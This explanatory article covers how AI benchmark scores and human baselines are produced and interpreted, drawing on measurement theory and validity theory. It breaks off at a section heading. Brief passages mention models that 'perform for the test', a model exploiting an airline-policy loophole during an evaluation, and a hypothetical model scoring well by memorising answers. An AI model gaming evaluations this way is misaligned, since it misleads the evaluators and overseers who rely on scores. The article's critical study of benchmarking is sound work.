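# Human baselines and the meaning of AI benchmark scores

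## What a benchmark score and a human baseline are

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI systems with one another and, often, with people. A claim that a system has reached "human level" in science or programming is normally based on comparing the system's benchmark score with a human baseline, which is a figure for how people perform on the same tasks.

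The word "benchmark" comes from surveying. Bridle (2026), in *Benchma(r)king*, describes a line that a surveyor chiselled into the wall of a Liverpool church in 1840 to hold an angle iron, or "bench", for a levelling rod. The mark was one hundred feet above sea level, and surveyors could measure other heights from it. In machine learning, in which programs learn from examples, benchmarks appeared in the late 1950s and became popular in the late 1980s, according to Moritz Hardt's article *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Many current benchmarks test large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and can attempt almost any task that a user puts into words.

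Developers use benchmark scores while building models. *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, an RLHF Book lecture on training language models, says that every training decision in the course is based on benchmark numbers, including which version of a model to release. Anka Reuel, who studies the quality of benchmarks, says in the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* that users consult them when choosing a model. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports. NIST also has an agreement to support AI evaluation when federal agencies buy systems. Forecasters extrapolate from past scores to estimate when systems will surpass a human baseline, and employers may use the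 same comparison to judge which work they could hand over to AI. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that AI oversight relies on benchmarks that fail to capture how models "perform for the test".

### How evaluators produce a score

Benchmark designers begin by choosing the items, the individual questions or tasks. For years they chose items that were text only, easy to grade, and solvable by human experts within several hours, as described in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI considers this approach obsolete because leading systems now score close to the maximum on such tests. The choice of items can decide which system ranks first. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* discusses RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated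 robot tasks on which OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average. Astra did badly at precise handling but very well at tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles into the largest possible number. A couple more precise-handling tasks might have put another model first.

Next, a system answers the items. A language model on its own only produces text, so evaluators place it in a harness, which is software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory and lets it work in repeated steps. They are therefore testing a system configuration, meaning a model together with its harness, tools and computing budget. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the developer Anthropic, likewise says that a test of an "agent" is a test of the harness and model working together. The wording of the prompt also matters. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance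 from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union, warns that a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

The scoring rule then turns responses into a number. It covers partial credit, the number of attempts and the treatment of cheating. Code, another language model or people can do the marking. Code is fast and gives the same result every time, but it can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computing tasks. If the instructions omit where to save a file but the automatic check looks in only one place, a system can fail despite following them. In another test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy that led to a better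 result for the customer, but the scoring rule counted it as a failure.

Finally, the evaluators average the marks to get a score, which on a simple benchmark is the share of items the system got right. Since a model's output varies from run to run, careful evaluators repeat the test and average over the runs too.

### One system, eight scores

In an invented example, a model answers a benchmark of 200 short questions about food-safety rules. Strict marking requires the exact wording of the answer key. Under strict marking and without web search, the model always gets 80 questions right, gets 60 right half the time, and never gets the other 60 right. With web search, the numbers are 120, 40 and 40. Lenient marking also accepts a correct answer in another form, such as "0 °F" where the key has "−18 °C". With or without search, lenient marking counts as right 20 of the questions that the model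 never gets right under strict marking.

With one attempt, no search and strict marking, the expected score is 80 plus half of 60, or 110 out of 200. The expected score rises if five attempts are allowed and a question counts as solved when any of them is right. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with chance *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For the coin-flip questions that is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, so about 58 of the 60 are expected to count as solved. The table gives the expected results, rounded to whole questions.

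| Tools | Attempts | Strict marking | Lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No web search | One | 110 (55%) | 130 (65%) |
| No web search | Five, any correct | 138 (69%) | 158 (79%) |
| Web search | One | 140 (70%) | 160 (80%) |
| Web search | Five, any correct | 159 (79.5%) | 179 (89.5%) |

The score runs from 55% to 89.5%, even though the questions and the model are the same in every row. All eight figures are correct, but they are useful for different practical purposes, so a report that gives only one should also give the conditions. Five attempts, for example, help only a user who can recognise the right answer among the five. A company that needs the right answer every time would count only the questions on which all five attempts succeed. With search and strict marking, there are 121 such questions, or 60.5%.

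### How researchers produce a human baseline

The reference group is the people whose performance supplies the human baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a way to compare systems with people across many mental abilities, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They should get the same instructions, response format and tools as the system. Other designers recruit specialists, because a random adult's score would tell them little about skill in, say, laboratory work.

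Pay and instructions also affect the result. A bonus for each correct answer gives people a financial reason to check their answers, which a flat fee does not. Checking answers is part of what testing professionals call "effort", which the assessment glossary of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines as how far a test-taker "appropriately participates". Time limits and permission to look things up also matter, just as search did for the invented model.

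Suppose the designers of the food-safety benchmark test 300 adults and ten professional inspectors, with no search, one answer per question and strict marking. The adults average 38% and the inspectors 68%. The best inspector gets 81%. For 95% of the questions, at least one of the ten inspectors, not always the same one, has the right answer. (These figures are invented too.) Each of the four could appear in a press release as "human level":

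- the average person, at 38%;
- the average expert, at 68%;
- the best person, at 81%;
- the group, at 95%.

The highest of ten scores is partly due to luck. If all ten inspectors were equally good, chance alone would on average put the top score as much as five points above their mean. Crediting the group with every question that any member got right gives the human side ten attempts at each question. A majority vote or a joint discussion would give different group scores.

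Under the same conditions the model scores 55%, above the average adult and below the average inspector. If a developer instead reports the 70% that the model scored with web search, the model appears to beat the inspectors, who had no web search. To catch such mismatches, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers must also report important differences between the human test and the AI test, and justify summarising the human results with anything other than the mean or the measure they used for the model.

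### Reliability, validity and two ways to read a score

Reliability is the degree to which a score would stay the same if the test were repeated. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the reliability of AI agents in a sense closer to the engineer's, that of a machine running without failure. How much a score varies depends on what counts as repeating the test. If evaluators run the invented model again on the same 200 questions, with search, one attempt and strict marking, only the results on the 40 coin-flip questions can change. The standard deviation is √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), about 3 questions, so most runs would score between 67% and 73%. If they write 200 new questions of the same kind, the score also depends on which questions they happen to write. The standard deviation rises to √(200 × 0.7 × 0.3), about 6.5 questions, and the likely range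 widens to 63% to 77%. NIST's report AI 800-3 likewise distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on similar questions in general. The inspectors' 68% lies inside both ranges, so a two-point lead over them would mean little even under equal conditions.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability, or "construct", it is said to measure, here perhaps "knowledge of food-safety rules". Even a perfectly repeatable score can be poor evidence. The 200 questions may leave out an important part of the subject, such as what to do when two rules conflict, or the score may depend on something irrelevant, such as the habit of writing temperatures in Celsius. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) make this objection to benchmarks that their users treat as measures of general ability. They argue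 that any benchmark is a finite collection from a particular context and cannot stand for something as broad as "language understanding", though they do not deny that such benchmarks have uses.

There are two ways to interpret a score. A norm-referenced interpretation compares it with the scores of a group of test-takers, for example by saying that the model did better than the average adult. A criterion-referenced interpretation relates it to what a test-taker with that score can do, often using a cut score, the point on the scale at which a decision changes. A food manufacturer that needs 95 correct answers in every 100 can reject a system that scores 70% without knowing how anyone else would do. The two can be combined, since the manufacturer may have chosen 95 by thinking of its own inspectors. On an unfamiliar benchmark, where nobody has set a cut score, a human baseline is often the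 only guide to what a score means. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends human baselines partly because they help readers tell whether 10% is a strong result or a poor one.

### Two separate questions

Is a benchmark score a property of a system, or a relation between a system, a task, a set of tools and a scoring rule? And must a human baseline be neutral to be useful? A neutral baseline would favour neither people nor machines, and would not depend on a debatable choice of which people to test and what to let them use.

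Whether a benchmark score is sound and whether a human baseline is neutral are separate questions, though the same examples raise both. A score can be a sound measurement with no human reference at all, so a biased human baseline does not show that the system's score is unsound. A car's fuel consumption depends on the route and the speed as well as on the car, and buyers can still use the figure if the test conditions are public. Similarly, the fact that scores depend on test conditions does not make human baselines useless, because a comparison can be useful without being neutral. A manufacturer may want to know whether an AI model with web search beats its own inspectors with their own handbooks. That comparison depends entirely on local staff and tools, so it would be a bad basis for a claim about humans in general, but it is the one the manufacturer needs.

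### The dispute over benchmarking as a science

Researchers disagree about how reliable benchmarks are. In October 2026 Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, gave an interview for Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), which presents him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be repaired. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". His article explains that, according to statistical theory, researchers should have kept the test questions locked away. Instead they put them on the internet and competed over them for years, which should have ruined the results. Yet when researchers later compared image-recognition models across different datasets, the order of the models stayed largely the same, although their accuracies changed. Hardt concludes that rankings are what benchmarks reliably provide.

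He doubts that this stability extends to language models. Nobody outside the developer knows what a model was trained on, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. He proposes giving every model the same preparation before testing. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) offers some support. In its experiments, models ranked differently on two sets of mathematics problems, but the two rankings became much more similar after equal preparation.

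Ben Recht, who has researched machine learning for nearly 25 years, writes in *Benchmarking Culture* that the field "has no foundation beyond evaluation" and advances only when someone shows that a method predicts well on shared data and others adopt it. He describes this without condemning it. Iranmanesh (2026) does not call benchmarking a mistake either, but warns that any single dominant criterion favours what it can measure and obscures the rest. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) argues that the practical problem is that developers know much better how to raise scores than how to build meaningful tests.

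If Hardt is right about rankings, comparisons between models and people are less reliable than comparisons between models. A statement such as "70% against 68%" relies on absolute scores, which do not carry over from one dataset to the next. Ranking the inspectors alongside the models would avoid that problem, but the evidence for stable rankings comes from models that learned from the same kind of data, and no one has prepared people and models for a test in the same way. Ranking would also leave open the scale type of the scores, meaning whether they support statements about the size of a gap or only about order.

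## What measurement theory says about benchmark scores

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation, such as how loud a sound seems, could be measured. After seven years its members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" meant. The psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped devise the loudness scale they were debating. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), he defined measurement broadly as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. On this view, almost any consistent scoring procedure measures something, and the useful question is what kind of scale it produces.

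### Four types of scale

Stevens classified measurement scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their information. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies this classification to AI, and the last column of the table gives its examples.

| Scale type | What the numbers support | Permitted change | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
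| Nominal | Same or different | Any relabelling | Numbers on football shirts | Type of model architecture |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Size of differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Degrees Celsius | Ability estimated with item response theory |
| Ratio | Ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length | Training time, energy use |

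The scale type of a benchmark score depends on what the score is used to measure. If a system answers 140 of 200 food safety questions correctly, that count is on a ratio scale, so 140 is twice 70. The scale is much weaker when the score is used to measure how much the system knows about food safety. Nothing shows that a system scoring 140 knows twice as much as one scoring 70, or that going from 70 to 80 takes the same improvement as going from 140 to 150, since the remaining questions may be harder.

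Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) find the same problem in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, their review of 210 safety benchmarks. They point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve users' exposure to harm. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

Stevens tolerated arithmetic on ordinal data. He wrote that means and standard deviations strictly assume more than order, but that psychologists who computed them anyway often got useful results. The size of the error depends on how unequal the steps of the scale are. Statisticians have objected even to this mild advice. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson criticise software designers for using the four scale types to guide data analysis. Anyone may do any calculation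 on benchmark scores, but the scale type is best treated as a limit on what they may conclude from the result.

### From an observed order to numbers

The representational theory of measurement is stricter than Stevens about how numbers may be assigned. Its main text is *Foundations of Measurement* (1971) by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the theory treats measurement as a mapping from relations among objects to relations among numbers. For example, a longer rod gets a larger number, and if two rods laid end to end match a third, their numbers add up to the third rod's number.

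A representation theorem states the conditions under which numbers can be assigned to objects so that they preserve the observed relations among those objects. A uniqueness theorem states which other sets of numbers would preserve the same relations, and so determines the scale type.

The ordinal case has a short proof. Take a finite number of AI systems, and write A ≽ B for "A is at least as capable as B". Suppose this relation is complete, meaning that for any two systems it holds in at least one direction, and transitive, meaning that A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C. For each system A, let φ(A) be the number of systems, including A itself, that A is at least as capable as.

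- If A ≽ B, transitivity means that A is at least as capable as everything on B's list, so φ(A) is at least φ(B).
- If A ≽ B is false, completeness means that B ≽ A. Everything on A's list is then on B's list too. B's list also has B itself, which A's list lacks, so φ(B) is larger than φ(A).

The numbers therefore reproduce the order exactly, but the scale is only ordinal because their squares, or any other numbers in the same order, would do the same. An interval scale requires further observations showing that the difference between A and B equals the difference between C and D. For length, one can make these observations by laying rods end to end, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent for the capabilities of AI systems.

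### Capability on a stated set of tasks

Perrier proposes building a measurement theory for AI on this foundation. Its basic relation is "system A is at least as capable as system B on task set T". The aim is to find a function φ_T that gives A a number at least as high as B's whenever the relation holds.

The relation has to include the tasks, T, because the order can change with them, as it does with RoboDojo's robot tasks. Without T, "A is more capable than B" is incomplete in the same way as "Leeds is nearer than York", which is true from some places and false from others. The description should also include the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, since web search alone raised the food-safety model's score above the inspectors'.

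Perrier also suggests that anyone who makes a measurement claim should declare four things: the objects, the number system, the rule that links them, and the changes to the numbers that leave the meaning intact. For a typical leaderboard, the objects would be system configurations under stated test conditions, the numbers would run from 0 to 100, and the rule would be the share of correct answers. If the claim is about ability, the permitted changes would have to include any that keep the order, unless the developer has evidence that the scores show more than order. Without that evidence, the developer could not consistently claim a 20% increase in intelligence, because changes that keep the order can alter percentages.

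The proposal is a research programme with no test data yet, and it leaves a difficulty in ordinary benchmark practice. If evaluators define "at least as capable" as "has at least as high a percentage", the relation must be complete and transitive, because the ordering of percentages is. The representation theorem then adds nothing, since the evaluators took the order from the numbers. To learn whether a scale exists, they need comparisons that could have turned out inconsistent, such as verdicts by judges who see two systems' answers side by side, or results from several benchmarks.

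### Cycles and ties

Three benchmarks can each rank three systems consistently and still give no overall order.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | A | B | C |
| Benchmark 2 | B | C | A |
| Benchmark 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three AI models are tested on three benchmarks. Model A beats model B on benchmarks 1 and 3, B beats C on 1 and 2, and C beats A on 2 and 3. An ordinal scale for "better on most benchmarks" would have to assign each model a number φ so that φ(A) > φ(B) > φ(C) > φ(A), which is impossible.

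If B is a group of human experts, then system A has surpassed the experts on most benchmarks and system C has not, even though C beats A on most benchmarks. "Human level" in this sense is therefore not a point on a single scale that systems pass one after another.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles among voters in 1785. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found them in a published collection of AI results covering 23 language models and 57 school and university subjects. In formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 was the fastest and GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers. If each criterion counts as one vote, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

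That figure does not show how often benchmarks of a single ability would produce cycles. Accuracy, speed and brevity are different qualities, and no one expects them to rank models alike. Two other tests found no cycles at all:

- *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared models' proposals for research ideas that an experiment could refute. It used 1,200 pairs of proposals, with each pair judged in both orders. In 250 cases the verdict depended on which proposal came first. The other 950 gave a strict ranking of the models, and the same ranking came back in all 10,000 random resamplings of the cases.
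- *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) ranked four models under 45 ways of scoring a financial language task. One model won every head-to-head comparison, while the scores of the other three overlapped.

Each test covers only one kind of task, where a single order is most plausible. Together, the three studies suggest that an overall order may exist for a narrow T and that evaluators should check for one before assuming one for a broad T.

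Averaging the ranks avoids cycles. In the three-benchmark example, every system has an average rank of 2, so they tie. But a third system can now change the order of two others. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models in high-school world history by average rank, then added a sixteenth, Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude 3 Opus had been ahead of GPT-3.5 and fell behind it, although neither model's results had changed. A majority count avoids this problem because it compares two models using only their own results, as *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) explains.

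Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that some such defect is unavoidable if a rule must handle every possible combination of rankings. With three or more candidates, no rule can always:

- give a consistent order;
- respect unanimous verdicts;
- ignore third candidates when it compares two;
- avoid copying one voter every time.

Real rankings are more regular than that. Majority voting gives a consistent order if the models can be lined up so that each criterion's ranking falls steadily on both sides of its top-ranked model. Gordienko and colleagues tried 3,486 combinations of models and criteria, and in 1,426 of them (about 41%) this condition held in all 57 subjects.

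Even on a single benchmark, "as good as" may not be transitive if small differences count as ties. Suppose evaluators treat any gap under four points as a tie, and three systems score 67%, 70% and 73%. The second ties with both of the others, but the third beats the first. Similarly, if a new system is "on a par with experts" and a cheaper one is "on a par with" the new system, the cheaper one may still be clearly worse than the experts.

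One way to avoid cycles is to call A more capable than B only when A does at least as well on every task and better on some. But this leaves many pairs unranked, including all three in the example. Perrier accepts that describing capability may require partial orders like this one, or several dimensions.

### Averages depend on the scale

Most published rankings are based on average scores. Averaging gives each system one number, so the ranking cannot contain a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But it assumes that the sizes of the differences between scores are meaningful, not just their order.

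| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Mean percentage | Mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 99% | 74.5% | 2.30 |
| Y | 76% | 76% | 76% | 1.15 |

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. At 50%, the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. At 99%, the odds are 99 and the log-odds are 4.60, so X's mean is 2.30. At 76%, the odds are about 3.17 and the log-odds are 1.15. Y has the higher mean in percentages and X has the higher mean in log-odds, although the higher scorer on each benchmark is the same on both scales.

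If benchmark scores only rank performances, without measuring the distances between them, whether an AI system is "above the human average" depends on the choice of scale. *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, an encyclopedia article, notes that science has little use for statements whose truth depends on that choice.

Even if each benchmark has an interval scale, the two scales need a common unit before their scores can be combined to rank the models. Y leads by 26 points on benchmark 1, and X leads by 23 on benchmark 2. If a point on benchmark 2 is worth 1.2 points on benchmark 1, X's lead is worth 27.6 points on benchmark 1, and X is ahead overall.

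The purpose of a comparison can determine the unit of measurement. A company that has equal numbers of both kinds of task, and gains the same from every correct answer, should use percentages. With 100 tasks of each kind, Y gets 152 of the 200 right and X gets 149. A company that loses money mainly through failures on the second kind of task should prefer X, which fails once in 100 attempts, while Y fails 24 times. Without such a purpose, choosing a scale requires a theory of how ability produces correct answers.

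### The Rasch model

Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, proposed such a theory in 1960. His model is one of the simplest in item response theory, the family of models that predict the chance of a correct answer from a test-taker's ability and an item's difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

In the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the system's ability minus the item's difficulty, which is a reason to prefer log-odds to percentages if the model is true. A system with ability 2 has a chance of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, of correctly answering an item of difficulty 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary and it is meaningless to call one system "twice as able" as another on this scale.

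Now compare system A, with ability 2, and system B, with ability 1, on two items.

| Item difficulty | A's chance | B's chance | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 73% | 15 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 62% | 38% | 24 | 1 |

The gap in log-odds is the same for every item, even though the gap in percentages varies, because the item's difficulty *d* cancels: (2 − *d*) − (1 − *d*) = 1. Evaluators can use this to test the model. Among items that exactly one of the two systems gets right, A should be the one that is right about 73% of the time, whether the items are easy or hard. If A's share is 73% on easy items but 50% on hard ones, the model is wrong for these systems.

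Rasch called this property "specific objectivity". A comparison of two test-takers is objective because it does not depend on which items they answered. It is specific because the claim covers only a stated frame of reference, which consists of a class of test-takers, a class of tasks and the conditions of testing.

It is not yet clear whether a single Rasch model can fit both people and AI models. Suppose food inspectors get 30% on questions that need arithmetic over a long table and 95% on questions about a photograph of a thermometer, and an AI model gets the reverse. In log-odds, the AI model leads by 3.8 on the first kind and trails by 3.8 on the second. The Rasch model might fit each group separately, but there is no single gap in ability between them. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which proposes a common scale, acknowledges the objection that difficulty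 may work very differently for people and machines.

The Rasch model also gives a justification for counting correct answers. *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab, discusses why some call the Rasch model "the measurement model". One reason is that, under the model, the total number of correct answers contains all the information in the data about ability. If a system got 140 items right, its estimated ability is the same whichever 140 they were.

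Richer models fit the data better but lose this advantage. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a model from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that gives each benchmark its own difficulty and slope. Two systems one unit apart in capability then differ by 1 in log-odds on a benchmark with slope 1, and by 2 on a benchmark with slope 2. Epoch must therefore estimate the slopes before it can compare systems across benchmarks.

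*Messier* (2026) fitted the plain Rasch model to a different collection of tasks for AI agents and compared the results with Epoch's index. The rank correlations were 0.84 for general capability (74 models), 0.85 for programming (56) and 0.84 for mathematics (63), where 1 would mean identical rankings. The check compared only ranks because the two collections contain different benchmarks. The agreement is evidence that the two scales put AI models in a similar order, but not that a gap of one unit means the same on both.

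Very easy and very hard items are a practical problem because they give little information about ability. *Efficiency*, a chapter by the Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the information in one answer as P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of success. That is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.01 when P is 99%, so evaluators would need about 25 of the easy items to learn as much as from one well-matched item. A perfect score gives no finite estimate of ability. If a reference group gets every item right, the measurement model can only place the group somewhere above the benchmark's range, and the group's distance from a system that scores 90% remains unknown.

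### Michell's objection

Supporters of the Rasch model claim that it yields an interval scale, and Wright, in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, says that it deliberately produces one from qualitative observations. The psychologist Joel Michell has argued that this assumes abilities are quantities, which psychologists ought to test. An attribute can be ordered without being a quantity, just as one can rank essays by elegance without supposing that the differences add up. According to Michell, psychologists adopted a loose definition of measurement, which hid the fact that they had never seriously tested whether abilities are quantities.

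According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that the models do provide a test. A researcher who fits one hypothesizes that the attribute is quantitative, and the data can refute that hypothesis. Researchers can support it indirectly by showing that the data have the kind of additive structure Duncan Luce and John Tukey described in 1964. Luce and Tukey showed how to measure two attributes from their joint effect without adding objects together. A system's ability and a task's easiness may jointly determine the success rate, just as the temperature and pressure of a gas jointly determine its volume.

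Additive structure has consequences that need only the order of the success rates. Take three systems with abilities *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, and three groups of tasks with easiness *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃. Suppose that the following two comparisons hold:

- system 1 does at least as well on group 2 as system 2 does on group 1, so *a*₁ + *e*₂ ≥ *a*₂ + *e*₁;
- system 2 does at least as well on group 3 as system 3 does on group 2, so *a*₂ + *e*₃ ≥ *a*₃ + *e*₂.

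Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives *a*₁ + *e*₃ ≥ *a*₃ + *e*₁. System 1 must therefore do at least as well on group 3 as system 3 does on group 1. If it clearly does worse, ability and easiness do not combine by addition.

AI systems are better subjects for this test than people. A person asked the same question 100 times will remember it, but an evaluator can restart a model each time and estimate its success rate as precisely as the budget allows.

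Even a perfect result would leave the choice of scale open. If we write *x* for exp(ability) and *d* for exp(difficulty), the Rasch formula becomes P = *x* / (*x* + *d*), which makes exactly the same predictions. On this scale, system A is about 2.7 times as able as B, while on the original scale it was one unit more able. This does not discredit interval scales, since length allows a similar choice if we record the logarithm of every length. But equal steps on the Rasch scale are equal in log-odds, and need not be equal in usefulness or in the effort of achieving them.

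Michell (2020) also rejects the representational theory, arguing from a realist philosophy of number. He holds that numbers are ratios that exist in the world and that scientists discover them by measuring, whereas in the representational theory, they assign them.

### Operationalism and pragmatic measurement

The physicist Percy Bridgman avoided the question of hidden quantities. In 1927 he wrote that by a concept "we mean ... nothing more than a set of operations", a position called operationalism. On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a light pulse are two different concepts, even though the results agree. It also implies that the eight food-safety benchmark scores in the earlier table each measure a different quantity.

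Strict operationalism also gives a different reason for testing people and systems under matched conditions. Most evaluators ask for matched conditions because comparisons seem unfair without them. For a strict operationalist, a model with web search and inspectors without it have scores in two different quantities, which can no more be ranked against each other than a weight and a length.

The position keeps claims modest, but it goes too far because it implies that a procedure cannot mismeasure the quantity it defines. Even the faulty file check in Terminal-Bench would be correct by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that scientists speak of errors and try to reduce them. This makes little sense unless a procedure can mismeasure a quantity.

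Bridgman later gave up the claim that operationalism was a complete theory of meaning. Even in 1927 he allowed scientists to use one name for the results of different procedures if the results agreed within experimental error. This weaker rule suits benchmarks well: when designers replace the items or the harness, they can run the same systems, and if possible the same people, on both versions and keep the old name only if the results agree.

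The statistician David Hand distinguishes representational measurement from what he calls pragmatic measurement, in which the procedure both defines and measures the attribute. The Apgar score for newborns is an example of pragmatic measurement. A doctor or midwife gives each of five signs, such as pulse and breathing, 0 to 2 points and adds them up. The total need not represent a natural quantity. The weights are a choice, judged by whether the total helps staff decide which babies need help.

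An average over a set of AI benchmarks is a pragmatic measurement in this sense. Its designers have to justify their choice of tasks and weights by what users can do with the result, and a different use may justify different weights. People may forget that the designers made these choices and mistake the average for a discovery about intelligence. Pragmatic measurement also needs evidence, but of a different kind. If procurement staff choose systems by the average, someone should check that systems with higher averages do better at the work they are bought for.

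### Property or relation

All of these accounts agree that a recorded score is the result of running a particular system configuration on particular tasks under a particular scoring rule. They disagree about whether the score also reflects something underlying that result.

| Account | Is there an underlying property? | What it needs from AI data |
|---|---|---|
| Representational theory | Allowed, not required | Comparisons made independently of the score, free of cycles, for a stated T and stated conditions |
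| Rasch model | Yes, a latent ability within a frame of reference | The same log-odds gap between two systems on easy and hard items |
| Michell's realism | Only if the attribute is a quantity | Direct tests of additive structure, before anyone reports intervals |
| Strict operationalism | No | A full record of the procedure |
| Pragmatic measurement | Not needed | Evidence that the number improves a stated decision |

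The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more recent view that distinguishes an instrument's reading from the value a scientist infers from it using a model. A benchmark score of 70% is a reading, while "this system's ability is 0.8 units above that one's, give or take 0.3" is an inferred value, which is only as reliable as the model used to infer it. Perrier takes a similar position, supposing that AI systems have stable hidden attributes and treating consistent, predictive results as evidence for them.

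The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that operationalism could not define dispositions such as "soluble in water". Sugar is soluble even while it is dry, and its solubility is a fact about sugar even though describing it requires mentioning water. How much dissolves depends on the temperature, so chemists state the temperature along with the amount. A capability can be a property of a system in the same way, as a disposition to succeed at certain tasks under certain conditions. A system can have such a disposition even if its score changes with the tools it is given. It would count against this view if scores changed so erratically that no model could predict a system's results under one set of conditions from its results under another.

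A scale of ability can support the claim that a system has reached human level only if the scale represents people as well as models, so checks of its consistency must include people. Evaluators must also use the same definition of ability for both. *Position* (2025) warns that different theories of capability define constructs that are not directly comparable. One theory measures average performance and another estimates mastery of a list of skills, so a human score from the first can't serve as a baseline for a system's score on the second.

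## When a score supports a claim about capability

A score of 90% on a mathematics benchmark is a system configuration's result on one test. Saying that the system can do mathematics is a prediction about how it will do on problems nobody has given it yet, and most people would read still more into the claim. If a student scores 90%, her teacher may assume that she can also explain her steps and notice an absurd answer, since these abilities tend to go together in people. Evaluators have to check whether they also go together in an AI model.

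*Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that benchmark scores are highly unsuitable for measuring competence that carries over to other tasks. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with human tests. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares psychology's three main theories of validity and asks which suits language models.

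### Three theories of validity

In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct such as mathematical ability gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network" of predictions. These predictions might be that people who do well in algebra also do well in geometry and have good working memory, and that mathematics scores have little to do with emotional intelligence. A mathematics test is valid if its scores fit these predictions.

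Samuel Messick (1989), and later Michael Kane, held that researchers validate interpretations and uses of test scores rather than the tests themselves. The same score may be good evidence for putting a student in an advanced class and poor evidence for hiring her as an accountant. Anyone who wants to use the score must justify each step from the score to the decision. Messick also counted the consequences of using a test as part of its validity.

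Denny Borsboom and two colleagues gave a stricter definition in 2004: a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. Correlation is not enough. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading scores because both increase with age, but shoe size does not measure reading ability.

Suppose a model scores 90% on a mathematics test because it has memorised the answers. The claim that it can do mathematics fails under all three theories, for different reasons. The network predicts that its score will correlate with its results on a fresh algebra test, but it will not. Nobody can justify generalising from these questions to new ones. And the model's score was caused by memorised answers rather than mathematical ability.

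Validity theorists disagree about how to treat a score that predicts something useful when nobody knows why. Messick and Kane could accept it for that use. Cronbach and Meehl would want to see the wider pattern of correlations, and Borsboom would not call the test valid unless a real attribute caused the differences in scores.

### Which theory suits language models

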